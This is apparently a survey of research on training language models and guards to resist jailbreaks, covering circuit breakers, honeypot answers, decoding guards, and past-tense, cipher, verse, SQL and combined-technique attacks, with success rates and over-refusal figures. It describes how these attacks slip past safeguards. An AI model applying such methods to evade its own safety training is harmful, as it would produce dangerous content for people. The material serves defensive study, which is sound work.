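$$L_{\text{CB}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\sum_{l}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_l^{\theta}, r_l^{\theta_0})\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\sum_{l}\big\lVert r_l^{\theta} - r_l^{\theta_0}\big\rVert^2$$

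Here $r_l$ is the model's internal state at layer $l$ as it processes the response, θ denotes the new weights, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original ones. The cosine is 1 when the new and old states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. The first term pushes the states for harmful answers away from their original directions. The second keeps the states for harmless answers and refusals close to the original ones, and λ balances the two terms. If the method works, a model tricked into starting a harmful answer no longer has the internal state it would need to continue.

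Because the loss is computed on the response, the developer doesn't need a transformed version of every prompt. The training set Simko and colleagues used contains about 5,000 harmful prompts with answers. If a model answers a reversed request in ordinary English, its internal states while writing the answer should closely resemble those for a plain request. A reply in Base64 might produce quite different states, so this reasoning applies better to disguised prompts than to disguised answers.

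Latent adversarial training applies the worst-case objective from image classification to these internal states:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta;\, h(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change of size at most ε to the activations $h(x)$, whereas the image version changed pixels. The developer doesn't have to list any ciphers or poems, because δ represents their possible effects on the model's internal state. But a real poem may change that state by more than ε, and the worst δ may not correspond to any text a person could type. The method also needs a search for the worst δ at every training step, which consistency training avoids.

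### Training a model to fail less harmfully

No training method makes a model refuse every attack, so Simko and colleagues tried to make the attacks that get past the defence return honeypots, which are responses that look harmful to an automatic judge but are useless in practice. A honeypot answer to the bread question would read like a confident recipe but tell the baker to leave dry flour in a cold oven for an hour.

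They had a model without safety training write such responses to harmful requests, and then trained other models to prefer them to truly harmful answers:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta(x,y_{hp}) - s_\theta(x,y_h) - m\big]\Big)$$

The score $s_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token of a response, $y_{hp}$ is the honeypot, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, and $m$ is the margin by which the honeypot's score should exceed the harmful answer's. This term is close to DPO without the reference model. Other parts of the loss make both responses less likely, so the model should still refuse if it can and produce a honeypot only when it would otherwise give a harmful answer.

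Four common judges flagged most honeypots as harmful, nearly as often as they flagged the real harmful answers. People rated the practical usefulness of the honeypots at 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.38 for the harmful answers.

The researchers added this preference to circuit breakers and to a simpler defence, which directly lowers the probability of harmful responses until they pass a fixed threshold. They then trained an attacking model to rewrite requests against each defended model. The table shows the average verdict of four judges and, separately, the verdict of one judge that looks for practical usefulness:

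| Model and defence | ASR without honeypots | ASR with honeypots | Usable answers without | Usable answers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, threshold | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, threshold | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breakers | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

Three of the four combinations improved a good deal, but Llama 3 with circuit breakers got worse on both measures. The researchers had tuned the strength of the preference using a different kind of attack, and that setting seems to have been too strong for this one. Accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

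The judge of usefulness was instructed to look for honeypots and mark them as useless, so its scores could overstate the method's benefit. However, human raters also found the answers less useful with honeypots. For Qwen3 8B with circuit breakers, they rated the usefulness of the answers the attacker obtained at 0.84 with honeypots and 1.95 without.

Honeypots also make the ASR harder to interpret. In tests on a different attack, the strongest preference raised the share of responses that one judge counted as harmful from 58% to 66%, but the usable share of those harmful responses fell from 58% to 43%. A developer who looked only at the ASR would have concluded that the training had failed. With encoded prompts, a model may also misread a harmless cipher and give a plausible but useless answer to an honest question. Simko and colleagues looked for misleading answers to harmless questions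 and mostly found none, but those questions were in plain language.

### Decoding before judging

An alternative to training on transformed prompts is to turn them back into plain text before a guard model classifies them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) searches each prompt for stretches of Base64 and decodes them, because the classifier otherwise labels encoded prompts as harmless.

Detecting Base64 text is harder than decoding it. The system checks whether each group of four characters uses only the Base64 alphabet, but every four-letter English word, such as "loaf", also passes this test. A decoder therefore has to check that the result is readable text, which rules out "loaf" because it decodes to three unreadable bytes.

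A more general clue is that encoded text breaks into many small tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the number of characters per token to detect Caesar ciphers, leetspeak, reversed text, binary and Base64. Going by the token counts for FlipAttack, reversing the letters of a prompt cuts this ratio by more than half. Reversing only the word order or turning a request into verse barely changes the ratio, so this check would probably miss both.

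A developer can ask a language model to restate the request instead of writing a decoder for each cipher. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) does this for models that accept images as well as text. The model first copies out any text in the image, then states in one or two sentences what the prompt plainly asks for. It is instructed not to answer or solve anything, so that the decoding step doesn't become a new target for attacks. The guard judges the restatement, and if it passes, the model answers the original prompt.

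The guard blocked 61% to 76% of the restated requests across nine kinds of attack. For one attack that hides a request in program code, it blocked only 18% to 27%, though it blocked 97.4% of the same kind of request in plain text. If the guard treats a faithful restatement like a plain request, only about a fifth to a quarter of these restatements kept the harmful meaning.

The approach suits encodings better than verse because a program can decode an encoded prompt into its exact words, encode them again and check that the result matches the prompt. No check on the text can show whether a model has restated a poem correctly, since several different requests could lie behind the same lines and the model has to choose one. If it restates the lines about a cold oven and a bowl of flour as a description of a kitchen, a harmful poem of the same kind would pass. If it reads too much into the imagery,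 the guard will block harmless poems.

Restating a poem could still help, because it may bring back the explicit words that the verse replaced. But the system has to be told to state the plain request rather than just paraphrase, since the attack by Yan and colleagues still succeeded more than half the time after paraphrasing. Because verse looks like ordinary language, the system would also have to restate every incoming prompt, which would take some extra computation and cause new mistakes on ordinary questions.

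*Blind, Not Weak* also runs the guard on the text before decoding, so that a bad restatement doesn't hide a request the guard would have caught. This extra check is less useful for verse, because the guard can miss the original poem, which lacks the usual words, and then miss the restatement, which has left out the request.

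## Does training protect against close variants of a known transformation?

Models and guards usually do well on new requests that use a transformation they were trained on. When the transformation changes slightly, their results vary widely, partly because a model may be unable to read the new variant.

### Requests in the past tense

Many language models from 2024 refused harmful requests in the present tense but answered them in the past tense, even though a question like "How did people bake bread?" has nearly the same answer as "How do I bake bread?" In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted it as broken if any of them drew a harmful answer. The attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o rose from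 1% for direct requests to 88%, or 65% under a second, stricter judge. A single rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR rose from 0% to 53%.

Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, with an ASR of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The past-tense attack was weaker on topics such as harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that those requests contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

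They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their training data contained 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and they tested the model on the other 50 requests. They kept the 394 refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them:

| Share of refusals in the data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | ASR, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
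|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could already interpret questions in the past tense, since it had been answering them. Eight or so examples for each of 50 requests taught it to refuse harmful requests in a form that its safety training had apparently left out. So few examples can't have taught it much English, so the model had lacked data rather than ability, and a small amount of data was enough to fix the problem. Something similar probably happened when well-known ciphers became somewhat less effective against GPT-4o.

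Part of the improvement came from general caution, though. With 5% refusals in the data, the model also refused 22 of 100 harmless requests on topics that matched the harmful ones. The 2% mix is better evidence that the model learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the ASR fell by 50 percentage points while refusals of harmless requests only rose from 3 to 6 out of 100. The zeros in the table are also uncertain, because with 50 test requests, a true ASR of up to about 7% could still produce no successes.

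The fine-tuning seems to increase over-refusal more in some models than in others. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated it on four small open models and measured over-refusal on harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, a training mix with 5% refusals lowered the past-tense ASR from 42% to 21% and raised over-refusal from 29% to 51%. A mix with 30% refusals lowered the ASR to 3% but raised over-refusal to 80%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the 5% mix lowered the ASR only from 51% to 47%. The 30% mix lowered it to 0%, but the model then refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts.

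Park and colleagues also tried a more targeted method. They found attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that matter only when a past-tense jailbreak succeeds, and adjusted those heads' output during fine-tuning. This lowered the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B to 8%, but over-refusal more than doubled, to 67%. That is still a better balance than the 30% mix gave.

Reasoning alone did not prevent past-tense attacks. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned about written safety rules before answering, had a past-tense ASR of 78%. In successful attacks, the reasoning summary often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model then treated the request as a historical question and answered it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of these answers were general and less useful to an attacker.

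Harmful prompts still succeeded more often in the past tense against models from late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful prompts about matters such as fraud and exam cheating, put each into four time frames in English and Hausa, and sent them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The average attack success rate was 84.4% in the past tense, 60.0% in the present and 42.8% in the future.

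The high present-tense rate calls for caution, because either many of the prompts were mild enough for these models to answer in any form, or the judge, which followed a strict rubric, counted harmless answers as failures. One past-tense prompt, for example, is about how students cheated in supervised exams five years ago, and a general answer would do little harm. The clearest comparison is GPT-5.1 in English, where the ASR rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past. So the gap evidently remained after an easy fix had been published. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies left past-tense examples out of their safety data, included too few, or decided that models may answer most questions about the past.

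### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues changed both the requests and the attacks between training and testing, whereas the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo changed only the requests. Their benchmark contains six attack strategies, including ciphers, conversations that lead gradually towards a harmful topic, and requests hidden inside code or a table. Each strategy has a known version, which the defender may see, and an altered version for testing. For example, the altered version of the gradual conversation puts the user's messages into leetspeak or Base64. The researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests for training, for testing known attacks and for testing altered ones.

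The defender starts with as few as one successful example of each attack strategy. A language model then writes 1,000 new prompts per strategy in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these prompts. The best one fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. With one observed example of each strategy, this method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of more than 240 on known attacks and more than 15 on altered ones.

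They trained only the guard, not the three chatbots behind it, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would learn as much from the same prompts. A guard's task is easier in one respect, because it can block a prompt it recognises as an attack without working out how to respond.

A simpler defence based on regular expressions (search patterns for text) also cut the ASR on known attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example. But it lost much more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard did, so the guard must have learned something broader than exact wording. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the single examples, its average ASR over known and altered attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated prompts.

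The cipher test, with Morse code as the altered form, is the most direct test of a close variant, but its outcome is hard to judge from the headline figures. The fifteen-fold reduction is an average over all six strategies, and Peng and colleagues show the results for each strategy only as a graph. If the six altered attacks had been equally successful to begin with, a guard that stopped the other five completely but still let through 38% of the Morse attacks that used to work would produce the same average.

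The guard could get a perfect score on Morse code by blocking anything that looks encoded, harmful or not. It could have learned to do this because its harmless training prompts came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which presumably contain very few ciphers. The encoded training prompts may also have encouraged this. In one published example, the language model was supposed to write a request for help breaking into a computer network in ASCII codes, but the numbers decode to a muddled question about how to ensure secure access to the network. A guard that trains on such prompts learns more about what ASCII codes look like than about harmful requests. In testing, the guard refused few ordinary conversations, but this wouldn't reveal whether it also blocked harmless prompts in Morse code, such as a bread recipe.

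Later work has applied frequent updates over longer periods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data and found that it got worse over the following nine months, as successful jailbreaks changed. Retraining the detector at regular intervals on its own labels let it keep up, because the attacks changed slowly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that monitors real traffic to a guard model and starts an update once it has confirmed a new form of jailbreak. Some attacks will succeed before the guard has trained on them, so this approach suits cases in which a single harmful answer does limited damage.

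### Distortions left out of the training data

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a small guard model for Russian and English (0.6 billion parameters) and reports results separately for each transformation, which makes it easier to compare those used in training with those that weren't. The developers added 52,493 of the model's 464,092 training rows (11.3%) as augmentation. Of these, 38,729 contain distorted text, and the rest are synthetic attack requests and harmless rewrites of them.

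The developers trained the guard on eight distortions, such as random capital letters, inserted symbols and Russian written in Latin letters. They applied the distortions to harmful and harmless text alike. They tested five of the eight, along with three that never appeared in training. Each test used about 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian:

| Distortion | In training | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
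|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replaced | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewording | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

On average, the guard missed 11% of harmful requests under the trained distortions and 14% under the untrained ones. These averages are close, but the three untrained distortions are not equally hard. Lower case leaves every word intact and is common in ordinary writing, so the guard needed no special training for it. Text in capitals resembles the random capitals the guard had trained on. Only informal rewording changes the words themselves, and the guard missed almost a third of the harmful requests reworded this way.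 This report classes informal rewording as a semantic rewrite, while the training distortions were mostly changes to characters, so this result is closer to a test on an untrained family.

A mistake by the developers provides a more direct test of close variants. The wrong-keyboard distortion imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so each letter becomes the English-layout character on the same key. In an early version, the training program turned five Russian letters into punctuation marks, while the test program left those letters unchanged. The Russian word for bread, "хлеб", contains two of these letters, so it became "[kt," in training but "хktб" in the test.

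With this mismatch, the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the wrong layout. After the developers made the two programs match and adjusted how often each distortion appeared, it missed 12.5%. They note that other things also changed between the two versions, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference. But the drop suggests that the guard had learned particular strings of characters more than the general idea of a wrong keyboard.

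An experiment on earlier versions supports the same conclusion. When the developers removed only the wrong-keyboard distortion from the training data, the share of harmful requests in that form that were missed rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, so training on the other distortions did not make up for its absence.

Adding data did not make the guard better at both catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. The version just before the released one missed only 6.1% of harmful requests in the wrong layout, but it flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. Six later rounds of added data never lowered both error rates on distorted text at once. The developers can't tell whether better data would help or whether a model this small has reached its limit. Using a larger model is evidently not enough by itself. On a set of difficult examples, a 32-billion-parameter model they had considered as a teacher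 flagged 82.7% of harmless requests in the wrong layout, compared with 25.3% for the small guard.

The error rates could also be somewhat optimistic, because the developers used this test set to guide development. Training on a distortion doesn't entirely remove its effect, even when the test uses the same distortion. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained a probe of a model's internal states on random mixtures of typos, altered capitals and altered punctuation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught between 93.8% and 98.0% of cases when tested on each of these distortions separately.

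### Can the model read the new variant?

The past-tense fix worked on text that the model could already read. With character-level changes, training may have to teach a model to read the text as well as how to respond to it. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) separates these two cases unusually well, although it doesn't study chatbots or jailbreaks. Khan and P tested Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options, by altering the text to make it pick a wrong one.

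Khan and P decided in advance which kinds of attack the defence could train on. They also trained a control model on the same number of extra rows, left unaltered. The training attacks included direct commands, typos, invisible characters and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The test attacks included new commands, false claims that a reviewer had approved an answer, and other character tricks such as Greek look-alike letters.

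Training lowered the success rate of the new sentence attacks from 33% in the control model to 3%. For the new character tricks, the rate fell only from 25% to 20%. Training on Cyrillic look-alikes therefore gave little protection against Greek ones and similar edits.

A likely reason is that these edits make the text harder for the model to read. One version of Laya lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible character was added after every letter, even though the text contained no instruction. The damage from character edits grew with the number of tokens. Learning to ignore a misleading sentence doesn't help a model read text that has been broken into unfamiliar fragments. Laya is fairly small, so larger models might handle these edits better.

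The 3% figure is also for an average attack, but an attacker can choose which attacks to use. The average of 34 test attacks succeeded on 5% of items against the trained model. An attacker who tried all 34 on each item and kept the best result would have succeeded on 58%.

Two studies of ciphers examine models that had already learned to read them. The first, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), deals with customers who fine-tune a company's model to converse in a secret code. The researchers trained a probe on the internal states of such models. Its training data covered ASCII codes, two random substitution alphabets, and a code that hides each word of a message at the start of a line of verse. They then tested it on three codes that it had not seen:

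| Untrained code | Closest trained code | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| A third random alphabet | Two other random alphabets | 96.8% |
| Words hidden at the ends of lines of verse | Words hidden at the starts of lines | 99.3% |
| Letters replaced by positions in a grid | None of the same kind | 99.5% |

A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, and adding a single kind of cipher to its training data greatly improved it. The researchers conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the particular code. Their test can't confirm this, because every encoded prompt in it was harmful. A probe that had only learned to recognise coded text would have scored just as well, and it too would have needed only one or two ciphers in its training data. Including harmless encoded prompts, such as questions about bread, would have distinguished the two explanations.

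The second study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), tested the same probe on Llama 3.1 with five ciphers, before and after fine-tuning taught the model to use them. The probe improved sharply on every cipher without being retrained. Its score rose to 98.85%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Here the probe had apparently failed because the model couldn't read the text, and once the model could, what the probe had already learned carried over.

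The two studies disagree on whether a probe needs examples written in a code once the model can read that code. This may be because one study's probe uses only the last token of a prompt, while the other's uses longer segments. Both studies are about monitors, and a chatbot that can read a cipher may still comply with harmful requests written in it, as GPT-4 did.

A program can decode close variants of some transformations without any training. *DecipherGuard* (2025) decodes prompts before a fine-tuned guard judges them, and its decoder handles all 25 possible shifts of the Caesar cipher. A model trained only on a shift of three might not handle a shift of eleven. But the researchers did not test the system on any attack left out of its training data, so its performance on other codes is unknown. They also used the same 1,879 harmful requests to build the training and test prompts.

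The evidence on close variants comes mostly from ciphers, distorted characters and changes of tense. The nearest thing to an untrained verse form is the code that hides a message in plain words at the ends of lines, but in a real sonnet or limerick the poem itself makes the request. None of these studies trains on sonnets and tests on limericks, or trains on reversed letters and tests on reversed word order. Training on one of those flips may not help much with the other, because only reversing letters breaks words into fragments.

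## Does training protect against kinds of attack the model has never seen?

The two hardest tests of transfer are kinds of attack absent from the training data and attackers who adapt. Several defences published in 2026 did well on the first test. In the clearest case, though, models trained only on plain harmful requests did about equally well, so training on attack prompts can't explain most of the transfer.

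To find out whether attack data help, a researcher has to train the same model twice by the same method, once with attack prompts and once with only plain requests, and test both versions on kinds of attack that were in neither training set. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one isn't enough, because the improvement could come from the method, ordinary safety data or a general increase in caution.

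### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, made this comparison. Their defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and turns the output of some attention heads up or down. It multiplies the output of each chosen head by

$$\alpha = \exp\!\Big[\lambda \tanh\!\Big(\frac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\Big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the head computes from its input text, and $w$ and $b$ are learned in training. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1 and λ is ln 5, the factor α stays between one fifth and five. While learning the factors, the training program also selects which 20% of the heads to adjust.

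The training set had only 30 prompts. Fifteen were harmful, each paired with a refusal based on the model's existing refusals, and fifteen were harmless, each paired with the model's normal answer. In the main version, the harmful prompts were a mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, and requests with a string of tokens that a search program had added to defeat the model. The researchers then tested five open models on 2,115 new harmful prompts of nine kinds.

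Without the defence, the models rejected 71% of these prompts on average. They rejected 96.58% after training on the mixture and 96.44% after training on plain requests alone. The gap between the last two figures is negligible, because repeating the training with different random seeds shifted the average by about as much.

The average includes some easy cases, because one of the nine kinds is the plain request and six others add a string found by automated search. The two kinds closest to semantic rewrites are human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request in response to the target's replies. After training only on plain requests, with no rewordings, the models rejected 94% of each, up from 57% for human-written jailbreaks and 49% for PAIR.

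The method mattered much more than the attack data. When Obidov and colleagues trained on the mixture but used fixed factors instead of ones that depend on the text, the rejection rate fell by 14 percentage points to 83%. Removing the attack prompts lowered it by 0.1 percentage points.

Training on attack prompts did help in one comparison. Models trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.5% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 93.8% for models trained only on plain requests. Neither group was trained on PAIR's prompts, so this is modest evidence that training on some rewordings protects against others. The models trained on jailbreaks also refused slightly more harmless prompts.

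These results seem to conflict with the WildJailbreak experiments, in which a model trained on plain requests still complied with 57.5% of jailbreaks. The difference may be due to how the models behaved before safety training. Without safety data, the WildJailbreak model answered most plain harmful requests, whereas the five models in the newer study already rejected 90% of them. Fifteen plain examples may be enough to strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but not to create one.

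All nine attacks leave the request in more or less readable language, and none is a flip, an encoding or a poem. The study therefore doesn't show whether strengthening a model's habit of refusal also leads it to refuse requests that it has to decode first.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 mixed prompts also produced a rejection rate of 96%, but mainly because the models had stopped working properly. They helped with only a quarter of everyday harmless instructions, and four of the five models scored about 24% on the MMLU exam, roughly what guessing would give.

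### Defences built for other purposes

Flipped text does appear in a study of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in a field such as medicine. People often download adapters that someone else trained without any safety data. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) built NeWTral to repair them. They trained pairs of adapters on the same subject, one with safety data and one without, and then trained a network to turn the unsafe weights into safer ones. The network takes only weights as input, not prompts. Across seven models, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on harmful prompts from about 70% to 13%.

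The researchers then tried FlipAttack in the mode that reverses word order, which the training had not covered. Before the repair, the models answered 4,226 of 4,800 flipped prompts. After it, they refused 48.8% of those 4,226.

Another set of results, averaged over all seven models, looks better. According to one judge, FlipAttack's success rate fell from 88.9% to 32.7%. These results come from a different sample than the earlier ones, and a response can be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. The same judge found that the success rate of plain harmful questions fell from 67.1% to 12.2%, so after training, flipped prompts still succeeded more than two and a half times as often as plain ones.

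Arazzi and colleagues also looked in a model's internal states for a sign that it had detected the harm. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in those states, so they measured how far each prompt pushed the model in that direction. Reversing the word order of harmful prompts lowered the measure from 45.0 to 34.2. The repair raised it by about 17, to 51.2, for these flipped prompts, by 36.7 for plain harmful prompts and by 6.1 for harmless questions.

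This suggests that the repaired model responds to harm in flipped text, though about half as strongly as in plain text. But the harmless questions were in normal word order, so part of the increase for flipped prompts could come from the reversal rather than the harm.

The training included no attack data, so that can't have caused this transfer. The translation of weights may not have caused it either. The FlipAttack comparison leaves out the adapters trained directly on safety data, which might have refused just as many flipped prompts. The comparison also used reversed word order, which is the mildest kind of flip.

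Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, designed their defence against programs that search for a string of tokens to add to a request. They trained models on harmful requests followed by random strings, some of which contained rare "trap" tokens. The training makes the trap tokens attractive to a search program but unlikely to produce a harmful answer. One part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \eta - \ell)\big]$$

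where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer after a string with a trap token. The model pays a penalty whenever $\ell$ is below η, which means that the harmful answer is still too probable.

They then tested three attacks that don't rely on adding a string found by search. Averaged over three models, success rates fell from 38% to 4% for human-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for DrAttack, which takes a request apart and has the model reassemble it, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, DrAttack still succeeded 21% of the time, and PAIR's rate fell only from 14% to 10%, a drop that could be chance with 100 requests.

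Du and colleagues also trained the same models to refuse the same harmful requests, without any traps. Against one string-searching attack, this refusal training roughly halved the success rate on two models and had no effect on the third. With Snare, only 4 of 300 attempts succeeded. The method clearly mattered against the kind of attack it was built for, but there is no such comparison for the other three attacks.

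The wider protection may come from Snare making harmful answers themselves less probable, since every jailbreak has to get the model to produce one. The models may also have become more cautious in general. The researchers checked for lost abilities with multiple-choice tests, on which an overcautious model can still score well.

### Where robustness did not carry over

The clearest failures of transfer come from models that score text instead of writing it, such as those a search engine may use to rank pages. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that anyone can check when such models fail. If a page about car insurance comes first in a search for bread recipes, the model has made a mistake, and no judge has to decide whether an answer was harmful.

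The researchers studied two kinds of threat. In the first, an attacker makes small edits to an irrelevant text, such as swapping letters or words, until it scores higher than a relevant one. In the second, the attacker inserts new text, such as an unrelated sentence that raises the page's score. They trained models against one threat at a time and tested them on both.

Training against either simple edits or inserted sentences often failed to help against the other. In rerankers, which order search results, an inserted sentence raised the score 21% of the time. Training on insertions cut this to 0.2%, but training on simple edits left it at 23%. Training on insertions didn't help against simple edits either, as attackers needed an average of 112 rounds of edits, down from 122.

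The results were different for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. After they were trained on insertions, the attacker needed 163 rounds of simple edits instead of 98. So whether robustness carried over depended on the type of model as well as on which attacks it was trained and tested against.

Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, an idea close to consistency training on reworded prompts. The gains were weak, and the rerankers became no more resistant to inserted sentences and slightly easier to defeat with edits. Combining several kinds of training was the most reliable approach. It cut the rerankers' failure rate on inserted sentences to 0.3% and raised the number of simple editing rounds needed to defeat them to 273.

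These models have at most 3 billion parameters and never have to refuse anything, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Still, they show that a model can become much more robust to one threat while staying just as vulnerable to another.

Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *StructTransform*, found a similar gap in chatbots from 2024. They rewrote harmful requests in formats meant for computers. For example, a request for a bread recipe might become a database query for ingredients and baking times, which the model would answer with made-up records. With up to ten attempts at each of 159 requests, they got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 17.0% of them using the data format JSON and 88.7% using the query language SQL.

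They suggest that safety training covered JSON, which appears in public collections of attacks, and that this protection didn't extend to SQL. GPT-4o's results fit the same pattern, at 62% for JSON and 96% for SQL, but the explanation is still a guess.

Yoosuf and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, one with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training. They report an ASR of 100% against most of the defences they tested, allowing eight attempts per request. An attack that worked half the time would break 99.6% of requests in eight independent attempts ($1 - 0.5^8$), so an ASR of 100% doesn't mean that a defence had no effect.

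Neither method relies on a list of known attacks, so both might have worked against prompts in an unfamiliar format. But the replies were in an unfamiliar format too, and circuit breakers are probably less effective against disguised answers than against disguised prompts.

Combining techniques can also defeat a model that mostly resists them one at a time. On Llama 3.2 90B, a role-play prompt succeeded on 17.5% of requests and an encoding on 5.4%. If those results were independent, trying both separately would succeed on about 22% of requests, but using both in one prompt succeeded on 36%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding both techniques to the JSON format raised the success rate from 17.0% to 93.7%.

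*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports a similar jump for a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The attack success rate was 14.3% for one familiar technique and 71.4% for three together. The researchers used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but these rates are the shares of categories in which the attack succeeded, one out of seven and five out of seven. With only seven categories, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

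The study also gives a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so the model may not have resisted the other two on their own. One pair of techniques worked as well as all three together. The researchers didn't train a model, so their explanation, overfitting in safety training, is untested. A direct test would be to train a model on each technique separately and then try the combination.

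### Attackers who adapt

All the attacks described so far, except PAIR and the searches for strings and edits, are fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they target. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

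Three of the 12 defences involved training a model on examples of attacks. One was circuit breakers, and the other two protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads for its user. The adaptive attacks succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time against these three, although a standard set of ready-made attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against one of them.

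Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize to an attacker who adapts. They think only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, like the worst-case method for images, has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. They tested whether each defence could fail and gave the attackers ample computing power, so the results give little indication of how hard each one was to break. Also, only one of the three trained defences, circuit breakers, deals with jailbreaks.

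The newer defences have faced weaker adaptive attackers, mostly in tests by their own developers. Obidov and colleagues ran two automated attacks directly against models trained only on plain requests. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time on average, compared with 41% on the undefended models. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time when it could adapt to the defended model, compared with 6% for ready-made PAIR prompts.

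Du and colleagues gave their attacker a list of all the trap tokens and up to 4,000 search steps, and the attack never succeeded. But they tested only one model and one search method. Nasr and colleagues consider that type of method unreliable against language models, so a better attack might have succeeded.

NeWTral failed against a different kind of attacker, who publishes an adapter designed to cancel the repair. After the repair, a model using this adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the manipulation. Arazzi and colleagues say NeWTral isn't meant to stop this kind of attacker.

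The table compares success rates for the same models without and with each defence. A dash means there is no matching figure for the undefended model.

| Study | Trained on | Held out | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obidov and colleagues | Plain requests | Eight kinds of attack prompt | 31% | 4% |
| Obidov and colleagues | Plain requests | Two automated adaptive attacks | 41% | 15% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Pairs of unsafe and safe adapters | Reversed word order | 89% | 33% |
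| Arazzi and colleagues | Pairs of unsafe and safe adapters | PAIR | 72% | 28% |
| Du and colleagues | Requests with random strings | Human-written jailbreaks | 38% | 4% |
| Du and colleagues | Requests with random strings | DrAttack | 41% | 8% |
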